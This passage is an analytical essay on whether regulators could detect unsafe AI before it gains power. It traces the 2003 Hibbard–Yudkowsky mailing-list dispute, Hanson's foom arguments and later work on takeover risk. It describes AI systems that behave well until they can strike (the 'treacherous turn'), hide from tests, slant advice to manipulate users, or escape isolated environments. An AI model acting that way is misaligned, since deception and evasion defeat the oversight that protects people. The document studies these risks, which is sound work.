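# Whether regulation and inspection can catch unsafe AI systems before they gain real-world power

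## The 2003 dispute over regulating AI

Most proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) rely on inspection. Someone independent of the developer examines a project, its computers or its AI system, and a government steps in if what they find looks dangerous. People have long asked whether inspectors could catch an unsafe AI in time. An unsafe AI here means one that would cause serious harm if it had the means, whether because of its own aims or its owner's.

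According to the argument from power, an AI must gain real-world power before it can do great harm, and nobody gains such power without leaving signs, so regulators who look for the signs can stop the AI first. Real-world power here means control over things outside the AI's own computation, such as money, machines, accounts, infrastructure or people's decisions. Most parts of this argument, and most of the objections to them, came up in May 2003 on two internet mailing lists. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued there that governments should regulate AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that regulation would not help.

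### The lists and the people on them

The main venue was the mailing list SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000 and lists its subjects as transhumanism (using technology to take people beyond their biological limits), superintelligent AI and threats to human existence. The name came from Yudkowsky's idea that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. One participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky started SL4 as an offshoot of an older list, the Extropians, for people who could think coherently about such technology. SL4 was moderated, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list. Many of the messages also went to a second list, on artificial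 general intelligence (AGI), or machines with the broad competence of a human mind.

Yudkowsky was 23 and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit founded in July 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and, some twenty years after this dispute, made AI governance one of its priorities. Hibbard had published a book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, in 2002. Ben Goertzel, who changed the course of the argument when he intervened halfway through, was building an AI system called Novamente. By 2012, he chaired a company of the same name and had founded a conference series on AGI (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*).

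They used two terms throughout their writing, "singularity" and "Friendly AI". The singularity was an idea of the writer Vernor Vinge. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) explains that once people build machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines will design better ones, which will design better ones still, and intelligence will rise explosively. What happens afterwards is very hard to predict. "Friendly AI", with a capital F, was SIAI's name for a machine that would go through this process and remain good for humanity. Its highest goal, or "supergoal", would be friendliness, and it would understand why its values were worth having well enough to improve on them, as people improve on theirs.

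### Critique and reply, 9 to 11 May

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) made four complaints about the institute's published plans, the first of them political. SIAI had written that any rules Congress enforced on AI would probably be "completely unworkable". It had added that rules were unnecessary because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get Friendliness right. Hibbard thought this naive about who would be in charge. He expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, but thought wealthy organisations would obtain them by reading the published work, by hiring or paying the researchers, or, in the case of governments, by seizing the research. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not five-thousand-dollar desktops, and would be given their owners' values,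 which were profit for a corporation and political and military power for a government. He argued that only a broad public movement, working through elected government and an agency to monitor AI development, could force those owners to protect everybody else. He had in mind something like the rules on cars, household chemicals and pollution.

The other, more technical complaints were that SIAI's guidelines used words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them, described friendliness in a way that only an already superintelligent machine could work out, and relied on too narrow a theory of intelligence. The first two also had political implications, because a rich organisation could interpret vague words to suit itself.

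Hibbard posted the critique to both lists on the afternoon of 9 May under the subject line *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky (2003) replied a little over five hours later that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who really knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it fair ones, and that people who fought over whose values to put in without knowing how were fighting over who got to commit suicide. He agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that enough computing power might let people produce intelligence by brute force without understanding it. He also knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem deeply enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

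He then listed six assumptions that he took to lie behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them:

1. AIs are powerful tools that amplify the short-term goals of their users, as any other technology does.
2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everybody has much the same theory and the same class of AI.
3. There is no rapid self-improvement and no "first" AI. AIs enter society a bit at a time, while everyone's technology improves at about the same rate.
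4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything. Giving it a morality is an easy problem, with reliable solutions that people can specify in full and understand.
5. Government workers can look at an AI design and tell what its morality does and whether it is safe.
6. Some features of a design make a socially important difference to the outcome, officials can understand them, and society's conflict of interest with the developers over those features matters more than how competent the developers are.

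The sixth is clumsily worded but important. Voting and regulation can settle conflicts of interest, such as when a profit-seeking company and the public want a system set differently. A vote is no use if neither the company's engineers nor the officials know what the settings do. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for programs that had large social effects but could *not* rapidly improve themselves. These were outside his concern, and if officials could understand the relevant choices, he might treat the matter as "ordinary politics".

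On 11 May 2003, Hibbard replied in order to the six points attributed to him and denied having made three of them. He had never said "short-term" or that building safe AI was easy, and he did not see where the third point came from, since his book discussed how AIs would evolve. On the second, he conceded that power depends on algorithms as well as computers, but argued that powerful organisations would have the important algorithms because these had proved impossible to keep secret for long. He defended the fifth with a comparison to officials who oversee nuclear plants. He also stood by the sixth, arguing that an AI built to maximize profit might enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and that one built for military victory might kill a lot of people. He added that he had never claimed safety was certain, only that unsafe AI was certain without a political movement.

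That narrowed the dispute more than either man acknowledged. They still disagreed about whether officials can judge a design, and whether the main danger is bad intent or error. The third point also remained unresolved. Yudkowsky was asking how fast a machine could improve itself, and Hibbard's reply on 11 May did not answer that question.

### Goertzel's division and the three policy choices

Durant Schoon, also on the list, pressed the point about speed by asking Hibbard to consider the worst case, an AI whose rise nobody can control. Schoon wrote that no regulatory guidelines would help then, and the machine would have to be its own moral guide. Hibbard quoted this message in his reply of 16 May 2003 and answered that SIAI was so afraid of a mistake in the AI's basic values that it left them vague, and that powerful people and institutions would exploit the vagueness. Samantha Atkins (2003)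 objected on different grounds, arguing that a public that could not find Iraq on a map was in no position to decide such things.

On 23 May Goertzel proposed that the whole discussion depended on whether people expected a "hard takeoff" or a "soft takeoff". Some thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely, in which a radical insight in AI design and a favourable run of self-improvement carry a single system far past human ability. Others expected a soft takeoff, in which people approach true AI gradually and peer review and government regulation are at least relevant. A hard takeoff takes machines from roughly human to far greater intelligence within hours to months, while a soft one takes years to decades. Goertzel himself expected something "semi-hard", and did not find that very reassuring. Years later, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010)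 wrote that SIAI's case for a hard takeoff ending in disaster made sense if one accepted the premises, which he did not.

In a message of 26 May 2003, Hibbard argued for a soft takeoff. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and the singularity to follow years or decades after that. He argued that a machine cannot reason about horses until it has connected the word to their sight, sound and smell, and that even a very intelligent machine would need long experience before it could judge well. He based his policy case, which considered three choices, on that forecast.

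A government can prohibit AI, leave it alone, or allow it and regulate it. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, had urged prohibition in *Wired* in April 2000. Hibbard thought this politically unlikely, because people would want the benefits of AI, and technically impossible, because nobody could stop outlaw projects without stopping technological progress worldwide. SIAI wanted governments to leave AI alone, as did most people on SL4, by Hibbard's count.

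He argues that governments can choose to leave AI unregulated only if their choice makes no difference. If the singularity comes too fast for them to respond, it will be too late for any regulation. If they do have time, the public will become frightened as soon as machines start to surprise it, and will no more tolerate unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns only whether voters will demand regulation, not whether regulation will work.

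He then answered nine objections. Three concerned his particular proposal, which was to build AIs that learn from rewards and to make human happiness the reward. The other six were about regulation as such:

- To the worry that officials could not understand the designs, he replied that some officials are very smart and that the burden of proof would lie on the designers.
- Would rules slow down the law-abiding and hand the race to outlaws? He thought not, because outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff while a government project could draw on vast funds. He pointed to a federal budget of about $2.3 trillion and worldwide spending on information technology of $3 trillion.
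- An outlaw project might use AI to attack the world with self-replicating nanotechnology. He granted this, but judged that regulation would add less to that risk than its absence would add to the risk of unsafe AI, which he put close to 1.0.
- Some countries might not regulate at all. He called this "a disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies would spread and cooperate in time.
- Nobody can follow an AI's thoughts, and AIs will design successors that no human regulator can understand. His answer was that the safety of an AI lies mainly in its values, and that an AI with safe values would design other safe AIs.
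- Would AIs then have to stay simple enough for regulators to follow? No, he said, because safe AIs could check one another's designs.

Much depends on the last two answers. By Hibbard's own account, human inspectors understand only the early machines and then rely on machines to inspect later ones, so everything depends on getting the first inspection right.

He closed by conceding that regulation is "not guaranteed to produce a safe singularity". He argued that it was still the best of the bad options, because prohibition was impossible and having no rules made disaster almost certain.

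### Yudkowsky's challenge

Such a comparison works only if some actual rule would lower the risk. On the same day, 26 May, Yudkowsky issued a challenge to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable," that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said that no proponent of AI regulation had yet met the challenge.

Hibbard began his reply of 29 May 2003 by conceding that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement. He said his argument rested on how likely disaster was without rules, and he did not claim to know all the answers about how to write them. He still proposed a rule, enforced by inspectors, that any learning machine above a set computing speed must start with human happiness as its only value.

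Yudkowsky had set two conditions for the rule, that it be enforceable and that it help. Hibbard had focused mostly on enforcement. Within hours, Yudkowsky disputed that the rule would help, arguing that an AI built to it would appear to work until it was able to win, and would then do something horrible. He also wrote on 29 May 2003 that democracy does not confer infallibility, and that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows. On 30 May, Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and left readers to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or SIAI.

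The two never settled the dispute. Hibbard kept arguing that SIAI had no substitute for government. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) predicted that if a small group built true AI first, the United States would take over the project, as it had suppressed the work of the cryptographer George Davida in 1977. The example is weaker evidence than it looks that governments can discover such work, because Davida had filed a patent application. In May 2006, before the Singularity Summit conference, Hibbard (2006) complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that no speaker would argue for regulation. The same day, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he asked whether SIAI meant to build AI first and let it take over the world before governments could react, and if not, who would enforce its design.

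### The argument from power in five steps

Behind the quarrel about Congress stands the more general claim that a dangerous AI would give itself away. Written out, it has five steps:

1. An AI can do great harm only if it holds real-world power.
2. Gaining that power leaves signs.
3. Inspectors can find the signs.
4. Inspectors can recognise from what they find that the system is dangerous.
5. Governments can act before the harm happens.

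The argument holds only if all five steps hold, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If, for illustration, each step had a 90 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 59 percent chance.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction. Hibbard made claims that supply most of its steps, but in different places and for different purposes, and he did not combine them in his messages of May 2003 or in his later papers. His 2005 paper comes closest. In it he calls intelligence "the ultimate source of power in the world" and writes that a superintelligent machine must learn through long contact with the human world, a process he expects to be "time consuming and hard to conceal". His 2006 texts contain less of the argument. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) concerns a dispute about whether a machine rewarded for human smiles would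 fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In the correspondence behind it, *Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), he remarks, "If it isn't intelligent, it isn't a threat", which is part of the first step, but he does not mention detection there.

Even the 2005 paper leaves a gap. Hibbard holds that intelligence brings power, but the first step depends on the claim that harm requires power, and that the power must come long enough before the harm for somebody to notice. Yudkowsky did not really contest that harm requires power. His warning about an AI that behaves well until it can win assumes that the AI must wait until it has the means. He denied that the waiting would be visible, so he disagreed with the second step.

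Most of the signs Hibbard described would reveal that somebody is building an AI. He thought that the first intelligent machines might stay hidden, but "probably not for long", because people in a wealthy and open society blow the whistle and exciting news gets out. He also thought that the resources and number of people involved would expose illegal projects. These signs may appear long before a machine has gained any power, which would help inspectors, but they don't show what a finished system is doing with its access to the world. Only his remark that learning is hard to conceal addresses that problem.

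Yudkowsky and Hibbard hardly disagreed about whether inspectors can find the signs. In his message of 10 May, Yudkowsky raised no doubt about finding large projects, and he agreed that the largest computers are the most dangerous, which if anything helps Hibbard's case. Hibbard himself conceded, while arguing against a ban in his 2005 paper, that advancing technology will make it steadily easier for organisations to build such machines undetected. He proposed using regulated superintelligent machines to detect them. He still campaigned for openness, and in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) he wanted overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects.

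Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed directly about whether inspectors can recognise the danger. This is Yudkowsky's fifth assumption, and Hibbard replied to it with his nuclear comparison. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Hibbard quoted in his 2006 message about the summit, had a broader doubt, that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. If so, inspectors can't reliably find or interpret the signs of danger once the machine is clever enough. Hibbard's answer was to design the AI not to want to harm people, which in effect means that inspection has to happen while the inspectors are still more intelligent than the AI.

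Whether governments can act in time depends on takeoff speed. In the 2005 paper, Hibbard cited Goertzel and acknowledged that if takeoff follows very soon after intelligent machines begin to affect the public, those who control the machines may control the world before the public has formed a policy. He wrote that he had "some reason for hope" because complex technologies often run late and because learning takes time. SIAI forecast that any rules from Congress would be unworkable, which would mean that even a government with plenty of warning could respond badly.

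## Whether an AI must gain visible power before it can do harm

The first two steps of the argument from power are that an AI needs real-world power to do great harm and that gaining this power leaves signs. Both sound close to common sense. A commenter under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that even a superintelligence would need machines and materials, and doubted that one could go from existing "in virtual space" to endangering people physically "without humans being aware if not actively involved". But people can actively help an AI gain power and see nothing wrong with it.

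### Capability and power

Hibbard treated intelligence as the source of all power, but an inspector has to distinguish an AI's capability, which is what it could do if it had the means, from its power, which is the means it controls. A program that can work out how to break into a bank has that capability even on a computer with no network connection, but it has no power over the bank until somebody connects the computer or carries out the plan.

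Automated trading contributed to the 2010 stock market "flash crash", which *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cites as a case of software doing damage before a human supervisor could react. The trading programs were not broadly intelligent, but they had power because their owners had connected them to the market.

The argument from power is attractive because regulators would not need to understand how an AI system works if they could monitor what it controls. A system's capability can grow inside one building, where only the developer's staff can measure it, but its power has to grow among banks, network operators, suppliers and customers, who keep their own records.

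Different kinds of power leave different traces, and most of the traces have innocent explanations.

| Kind of power | Signs of gaining it | Why people might miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Payments, new accounts, identity checks, tax records | The money moves through the owner's ordinary accounts |
| Computers | Rental bills, electricity use, strange programs on other people's machines | Cloud companies rent to customers by the hour, and the owner of a hijacked machine may not notice |
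| Access to systems | Logins, new permissions, network traffic | An employee granted the access for a routine job |
| Influence over people | Messages, and decisions that change after them | Each conversation is private and looks like advice |
| Physical machines | Purchases, deliveries, visible movement | The machines belong to somebody who already uses AI to run them |

How useful these signs are depends a lot on how the AI gets power. A victim of theft may notice that something is missing, but when power is granted, the only traces are a contract and an invoice, and nobody has a reason to complain. Renting is harder to classify. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AI with some money could spend all of it on renting computers for a short time, and so have far more computing power than its budget would normally buy. It would look like a good customer to the company renting out the machines.

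Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe two ways an AI might wield power. It might make decisions directly, as a company executive does, or it might carry out human decisions so thoroughly that the people making them cannot do without it, for instance by handling the countless small tasks that keep a company running. In the second case, an inspector would find a human formally in charge, even though that person depended on the AI.

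### Why a dangerous AI should be hard to miss

In his critique of 9 May 2003, Hibbard wrote that the dangerous AIs would be those "capable of developing close personal relations with huge numbers of people", and that wealthy organisations would operate them. He gave his reasons in 2005. A person can know about 200 others well, he wrote, but a machine whose intelligence kept growing would have no such limit. A machine that knew everyone, and understood how they all dealt with one another, could predict and manipulate the economy and politics.

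If Hibbard was right, the first two steps fit together. An AI that draws its power from relations with millions of people cannot stay secret. But each person sees only a helpful machine in a single conversation, and the AI's power comes from all the conversations together.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more general case. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are each good for improving the others. It plans to spend millions improving them in private, perhaps selling a few minor patents but keeping the main advances to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter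 and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. His team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 showed them to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. If any small group was going to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, it should have been this one. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. So a team that wants to grow powerful must either deal with the outside world and become visible, or hide and do without most of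 those insights.

Hanson also listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the others, including leaks of information and shared technical standards, which narrow the gap. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had been less one-sided than the origin of life, in which one form seems to have wiped out every other. On 18 November 2008 he gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and said that Yudkowsky seemed to put the chance at over 10 percent.

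Yudkowsky pointed to the origin of life in reply. The first molecule that copied itself, together with all its copies, probably weighed far less than any one mountain on the early Earth, so an observer judging by size would have overlooked it. The copies mattered because some contained errors, and a few of those errors made the molecule better at copying itself, which began a search for better designs. Yudkowsky argued that the quality of the search matters more than the amount of material behind it. If this is also true of AI, a project's resources may be a poor guide to how soon it could overtake everyone else.

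Hanson accepted the history but disputed how Yudkowsky used it. He objected that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few other analysts had adopted or tested on other events, while Hanson used ideas that economists had long applied to growth. The two cases also differ in that the first replicator had no rivals or observers, whereas an AI project starts out among competitors, customers and police. Yudkowsky mentioned monitoring and the speed of enforcement in the debate, but as factors that other people emphasised. He focused mostly on self-improvement.

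Hanson thinks society already has inspectors in a loose sense, and he has never used his argument to call for formal ones. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson (2017) compared AIs with firms, cities and nations, most of which he described as much more powerful and smarter than most individuals. Outsiders keep these bodies in check by suing them, no longer buying from them, shunning them or voting against them, without approving their actions in advance or knowing their motives in detail. His one exception was a small system that quickly becomes better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or improving itself. Law and competition might fail to control such a system, so safety would depend more on its makers' initial design.

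Hanson has kept to this view. In a September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he said he expected people to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) argued that the runaway scenario needs a sudden advance that improves abilities across the board and that one project keeps secret for a long time. He considered each of these rare and the combination rarer still. He also thought it unlikely that owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable AI would fail to notice a radical change in its goals.

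This is a good argument against the possibility that a secret project could outgrow the rest of the world unnoticed, though its strength depends on the speed of takeoff. It is much weaker against the danger from an AI that grows in public, with its owner's approval, by selling its services to everyone.

### Making an AI earn its power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deal with that second kind of growth in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can keep control of very capable systems by limiting what those systems can affect. Most of the methods they suggest come from computer security and engineering, such as giving a program only the permissions its task requires, logging and auditing what it does, and building in automatic cut-offs for when something goes wrong.

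Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system would have to work reliably where little was at stake before anyone put it in charge of anything important. They apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as it can. A system that took its orders so literally, they argue, would fail at the less important tasks, so nobody would give it an important one. On this view, an AI gains power roughly as a new employee gains responsibility, and its failures come early and do little harm.

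Yudkowsky wrote that a young Friendly AI should not be "meddling in the real world at all". In his reply of 11 May 2003, Hibbard agreed that young AIs should have limited access to senses and actions, but said that an AI would need contact with large numbers of people to learn what human beings value. By Hibbard's own standard, such contact is what makes an AI dangerous, so training would already give the AI some of the power its makers were trying to withhold.

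Limiting an AI's power also requires owners who know what the limits are and want to keep them. They may not want to, because a company that gives its AI wider access than its rivals do may get more work out of it. They may also be wrong about the limits. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems from test environments that their developers had thought were isolated. Still, the essay makes the second step more precise than Hibbard did. Operators can make gains in power leave signs by granting every permission separately and logging its use.

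### The AI that waits

A trial period catches systems that fail when little is at stake. In a message of 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky described a system that would pass such a trial. Hibbard had proposed rewarding AIs for human happiness, as shown in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky answered that vast numbers of tiny mechanical mannequins would satisfy such an AI just as well. He described "a nice, invisible, silent kill", in which the AI would appear to work for as long as it lacked the physical ability to replace people with mannequins or calculated that it would lose the fight.

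Hibbard himself had given a reason for such a machine to wait. In his message of 29 May 2003, sent some hours before Yudkowsky's, he warned that if an AI grew fast without instantly eliminating human governments, they might react defensively, in a kind of "national security war over AI". A machine that could foresee this reaction would do better not to provoke it.

In his reply of 30 May 2003, Hibbard denied that an intelligent machine would want the mannequins. Intelligence, he wrote, means having a model of the world and using it to predict the long-term effects of one's behaviour. A machine with a good model would learn that human happiness goes with family life, food and shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He himself enjoyed the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. In 2006 he accused Yudkowsky of assuming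 a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered this objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI may understand what its programmers meant, but if its goal is what they actually wrote, it will pursue that goal, and understanding their intentions gives it no reason to stop. A machine could therefore tell people from dolls and still prefer the dolls. Hibbard hoped that learning would move a simple initial value towards the richer human one. It might, but intelligence alone does not guarantee it. His reply also addressed only what goals the machine would have, not how an inspector could check them.

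Bostrom also gave Yudkowsky's scenario its current name, the "treacherous turn". In this scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so more skilfully as it becomes smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Bostrom imagined that in the years before this, early systems would cause accidents and smarter ones would cause fewer, so people would reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. Developers would then test an advanced system in a closed environment, see it behave well, and let it out. But one would expect good behaviour under these conditions from both a friendly system and an unfriendly one that understands its position.

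In a hypothetical trial, 100 AI systems each attempt 100 low-stakes tasks. Eighty are safe, ten are clumsy and fail visibly on 5 percent of tasks, and ten behave well while they wait for a chance to do harm. A clumsy system has only about a 0.6 percent chance of a clean record, so the trial will probably catch all ten. It catches none of the waiting systems, which then make up about 11 percent of the systems with a clean record, up from 10 percent of all systems at the start. Their owners also trust them more after the trial.

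The result depends on a waiting system never giving itself away. If each one had a 1 percent chance of doing so on every task, fewer than four of the ten would escape detection. Concealment is a skill that an AI would have to acquire before doing anything that showed why it was needed. Hanson's remark about owners who test and monitor depends on the assumption that systems will give themselves away often enough to be caught. That assumption is less safe because some models can detect when they are being tested.

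Bostrom's machine, like Yudkowsky's, needs power before it can strike, so the first step still holds. The silent kill is a bigger problem for the second step, though a smaller one than the word "invisible" suggests. Nobody can see the AI's intention, but it still has to get the means from somewhere. Bostrom imagined a phase of secret preparation, and a machine that stole computers or money during this phase would run the risks listed in the table. But it may not have to steal anything, because people will give it what it needs if it has behaved well for long enough.

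### Power that people hand over

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI ever schemed or broke a rule. They focus on large social systems, above all the economy, the state and culture. These systems have served human interests partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they could not work without people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only through people who find them worth repeating.

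When AI can do people's work more cheaply, companies and governments depend less on people. A firm that replaces its staff with AI undercuts one that does not. A government that gets its revenue from automated industry has less reason to worry about what its citizens think. These changes reinforce one another, since wealthy companies can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Each decision may be legal, sensible and popular, but people may end up with no practical way to reverse them.

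Parts of this argument are older. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that as society came to rely on AIs, it would become ever harder to replace them, "even if they no longer remained subservient". In a 2005 paper, Hibbard expected machines to eventually take over every job, and warned that intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. He thought that if machines came to rule or own the world, they would more likely do so for a human elite than for themselves.

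Power of this kind leaves plenty of signs in employment figures, company accounts, military budgets and government contracts. So the second step holds, but it gives an inspector little to act on. Each system the inspector examines is doing what its owner asked, and the harm comes from what all the systems together have displaced. A regulator could stop any one of them without changing the overall trend, and would need a good reason to do so.

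The natural reply is Hanson's comparison with organisations. People already live among bodies much more powerful than themselves and keep them in order through law, competition and politics. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these checks work because the powerful bodies depend on the people who apply them, whereas a strike would have little effect on a company without workers. Hanson is also less troubled by the outcome. In a 2017 essay he observed that every generation loses control of the world to the next, and he thought that keeping humans in charge of all future generations was very hard and "not obviously worth solving". Those who share that view may not count gradual disempowerment as a harm.

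Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the forecast. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and a growing share of human work to consist of supervising it. If they are right, people will stay necessary and keep their leverage, as long as they really supervise. A person who approves a machine's recommendations without time to check them is what Sotala and Yampolskiy describe as someone who appears to be in charge but relies on the AI.

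### Harm that needs little power

Other harms contradict the first step more directly. An AI needs no money, machines or accounts of its own to explain to someone how to make a weapon. Hibbard's test would miss such a system because the test applies to systems with close relations with huge numbers of people, and this harm requires only one user.

He did consider something similar, an outlaw project that uses AI to mount a nanotechnology attack. In his message of 26 May 2003 he pointed out that people might carry out such an attack, or one using engineered microbes, without any AI. This is a fair reason to prefer regulation to no regulation. But it doesn't support the claim that great harm requires an AI with great power, because in his example the AI supplies the knowledge and its owners carry out the attack.

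A defender of the argument can reply that somebody still needs power, because a person with the instructions must also have a laboratory, materials and some skill, and getting these leaves traces. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend concentrating on defences outside the model. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish an honest seller from someone trying to steal passwords, so the main defences have to be elsewhere, such as in email filters. By the same reasoning, a supplier of dangerous biological material may be better placed to stop an attack than anyone who inspects the AI.

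The reply preserves a version of the second step, but the signs now reveal what the user is doing rather than what the model is doing. They also appear only after the model has produced the dangerous text, perhaps long after. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to run, there may be no company with a record of the conversation.

Computer attacks are an even harder case for the argument, because an attacker may need hardly any physical means. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of two computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in fourteen hours, and the later Slammer worm reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Neither worm was intelligent, and neither had any significant power before its release. The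 argument's first step, that harm requires power, still holds, since a worm does its damage through computers it has come to control. But the worms gained power and did harm almost simultaneously. A regulator needs time to act between the two, and showing that harm requires power does not show that there will be any.

### Influence through people

An AI that can persuade people may not need to control anything else, since people can use their own hands, bank accounts and passwords on its behalf. Hibbard feared this power most. In 2003 there was little evidence about whether machines could have it, but there is more now.

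In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The result bears on a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also objected that many persuasion experiments asked subjects to give up nothing, or only to give a small bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. The donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study involved real money, so it goes further than a study that only asks for opinions. But it does not quite refute the prediction, because someone who gives to a cause after a good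 conversation may be glad to have done so, and giving to a cause is different from handing over the password to an employer's network.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. On Hibbard's figure of 200 acquaintances each, it would take six million people, with no acquaintances in common, to know as many. A wealthy organisation runs the service, as he predicted. It is less clear whether the relations are "close", since many of those users presumably ask for a recipe or a piece of code and leave. Holding many separate conversations also does not by itself give a system an understanding of how all the people in them deal with one another, and Hibbard thought the power came from that understanding.

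His criterion has therefore proved easy to apply but not very informative. Anyone can see that huge numbers of people talk to ChatGPT. If that were a sufficient sign of danger, regulators would have had to act against one of the most widely used products in the world. Otherwise, they need to know what the system is doing with its influence.

Crude manipulation on a large scale would probably come to light soon because some of its targets would complain. A slight, consistent slant in ordinary advice would be harder to notice. If a system had 1.2 billion users and the slant changed one decision a week for one user in a thousand, it would change 1.2 million decisions a week, and hardly any of the people making them would have reason to suspect it. Detecting the slant would require comparing a large number of conversations or running an experiment to look for it. The company has the conversations,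 but an inspector would need access to them or to the model.

### What is left of the two steps

The first step, that an AI must have power before it can do great harm, is true if "power" includes whatever a user or a persuaded stranger can do on the AI's behalf. But then it is nearly true by definition, and it provides no warning, because those people may have had the necessary power all along. The step is false if it means that the AI itself must control a great deal, since an AI could contribute to great harm just by helping someone with a weapon.

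The claim is easier to defend if it covers only an AI that sets out to overpower the rest of the world against its owner's wishes. Such an AI would need resources on a large scale, and taking them would leave victims, bills and records. Hanson's arguments support this, provided that the growth is slow enough for people to notice and respond. Power that owners grant willingly would leave even clearer signs, especially if operators log every permission, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But those signs wouldn't show whether the AI was dangerous, because the same contracts and logins would appear whether it was safe, waiting for a chance to do harm, or one of thousands of individually harmless systems slowly making people unnecessary.

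A regulator who waits for an AI to become powerful may well see it happen and have no reason to object. The regulator could instead start earlier, with AI projects that are still buying chips and hiring staff.

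## Finding AI projects by their chips, electricity and staff

An AI project that is still buying chips and hiring staff may have no real-world power yet, but it already has suppliers, an electricity bill and a payroll. Hibbard wanted to use these to find AI projects. On 29 May 2003, he drafted a one-sentence rule in answer to Yudkowsky's challenge, and much of the rest of his message dealt with enforcement.

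### Hibbard's limit

Hibbard's proposed rule required a machine to start with human happiness as its only value if it learned, meaning that its responses changed over time, and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second. He wanted N to be high enough to exempt ordinary applications and low enough to catch any intelligence well above the human level. Based on various experts' opinions, he guessed 10¹⁵, or a million billion. Most weather models would be exempt at any speed because they do not learn. The owner of a learning program that needed more speed for a mundane purpose could apply for an exemption, and inspectors would check how the owner used it.

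In the strict version of Hibbard's plan, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above the limit. In a looser version, the government could also license outside projects. Both versions required finding illegal projects, which Hibbard suggested doing by looking for computing resources and expert designers.

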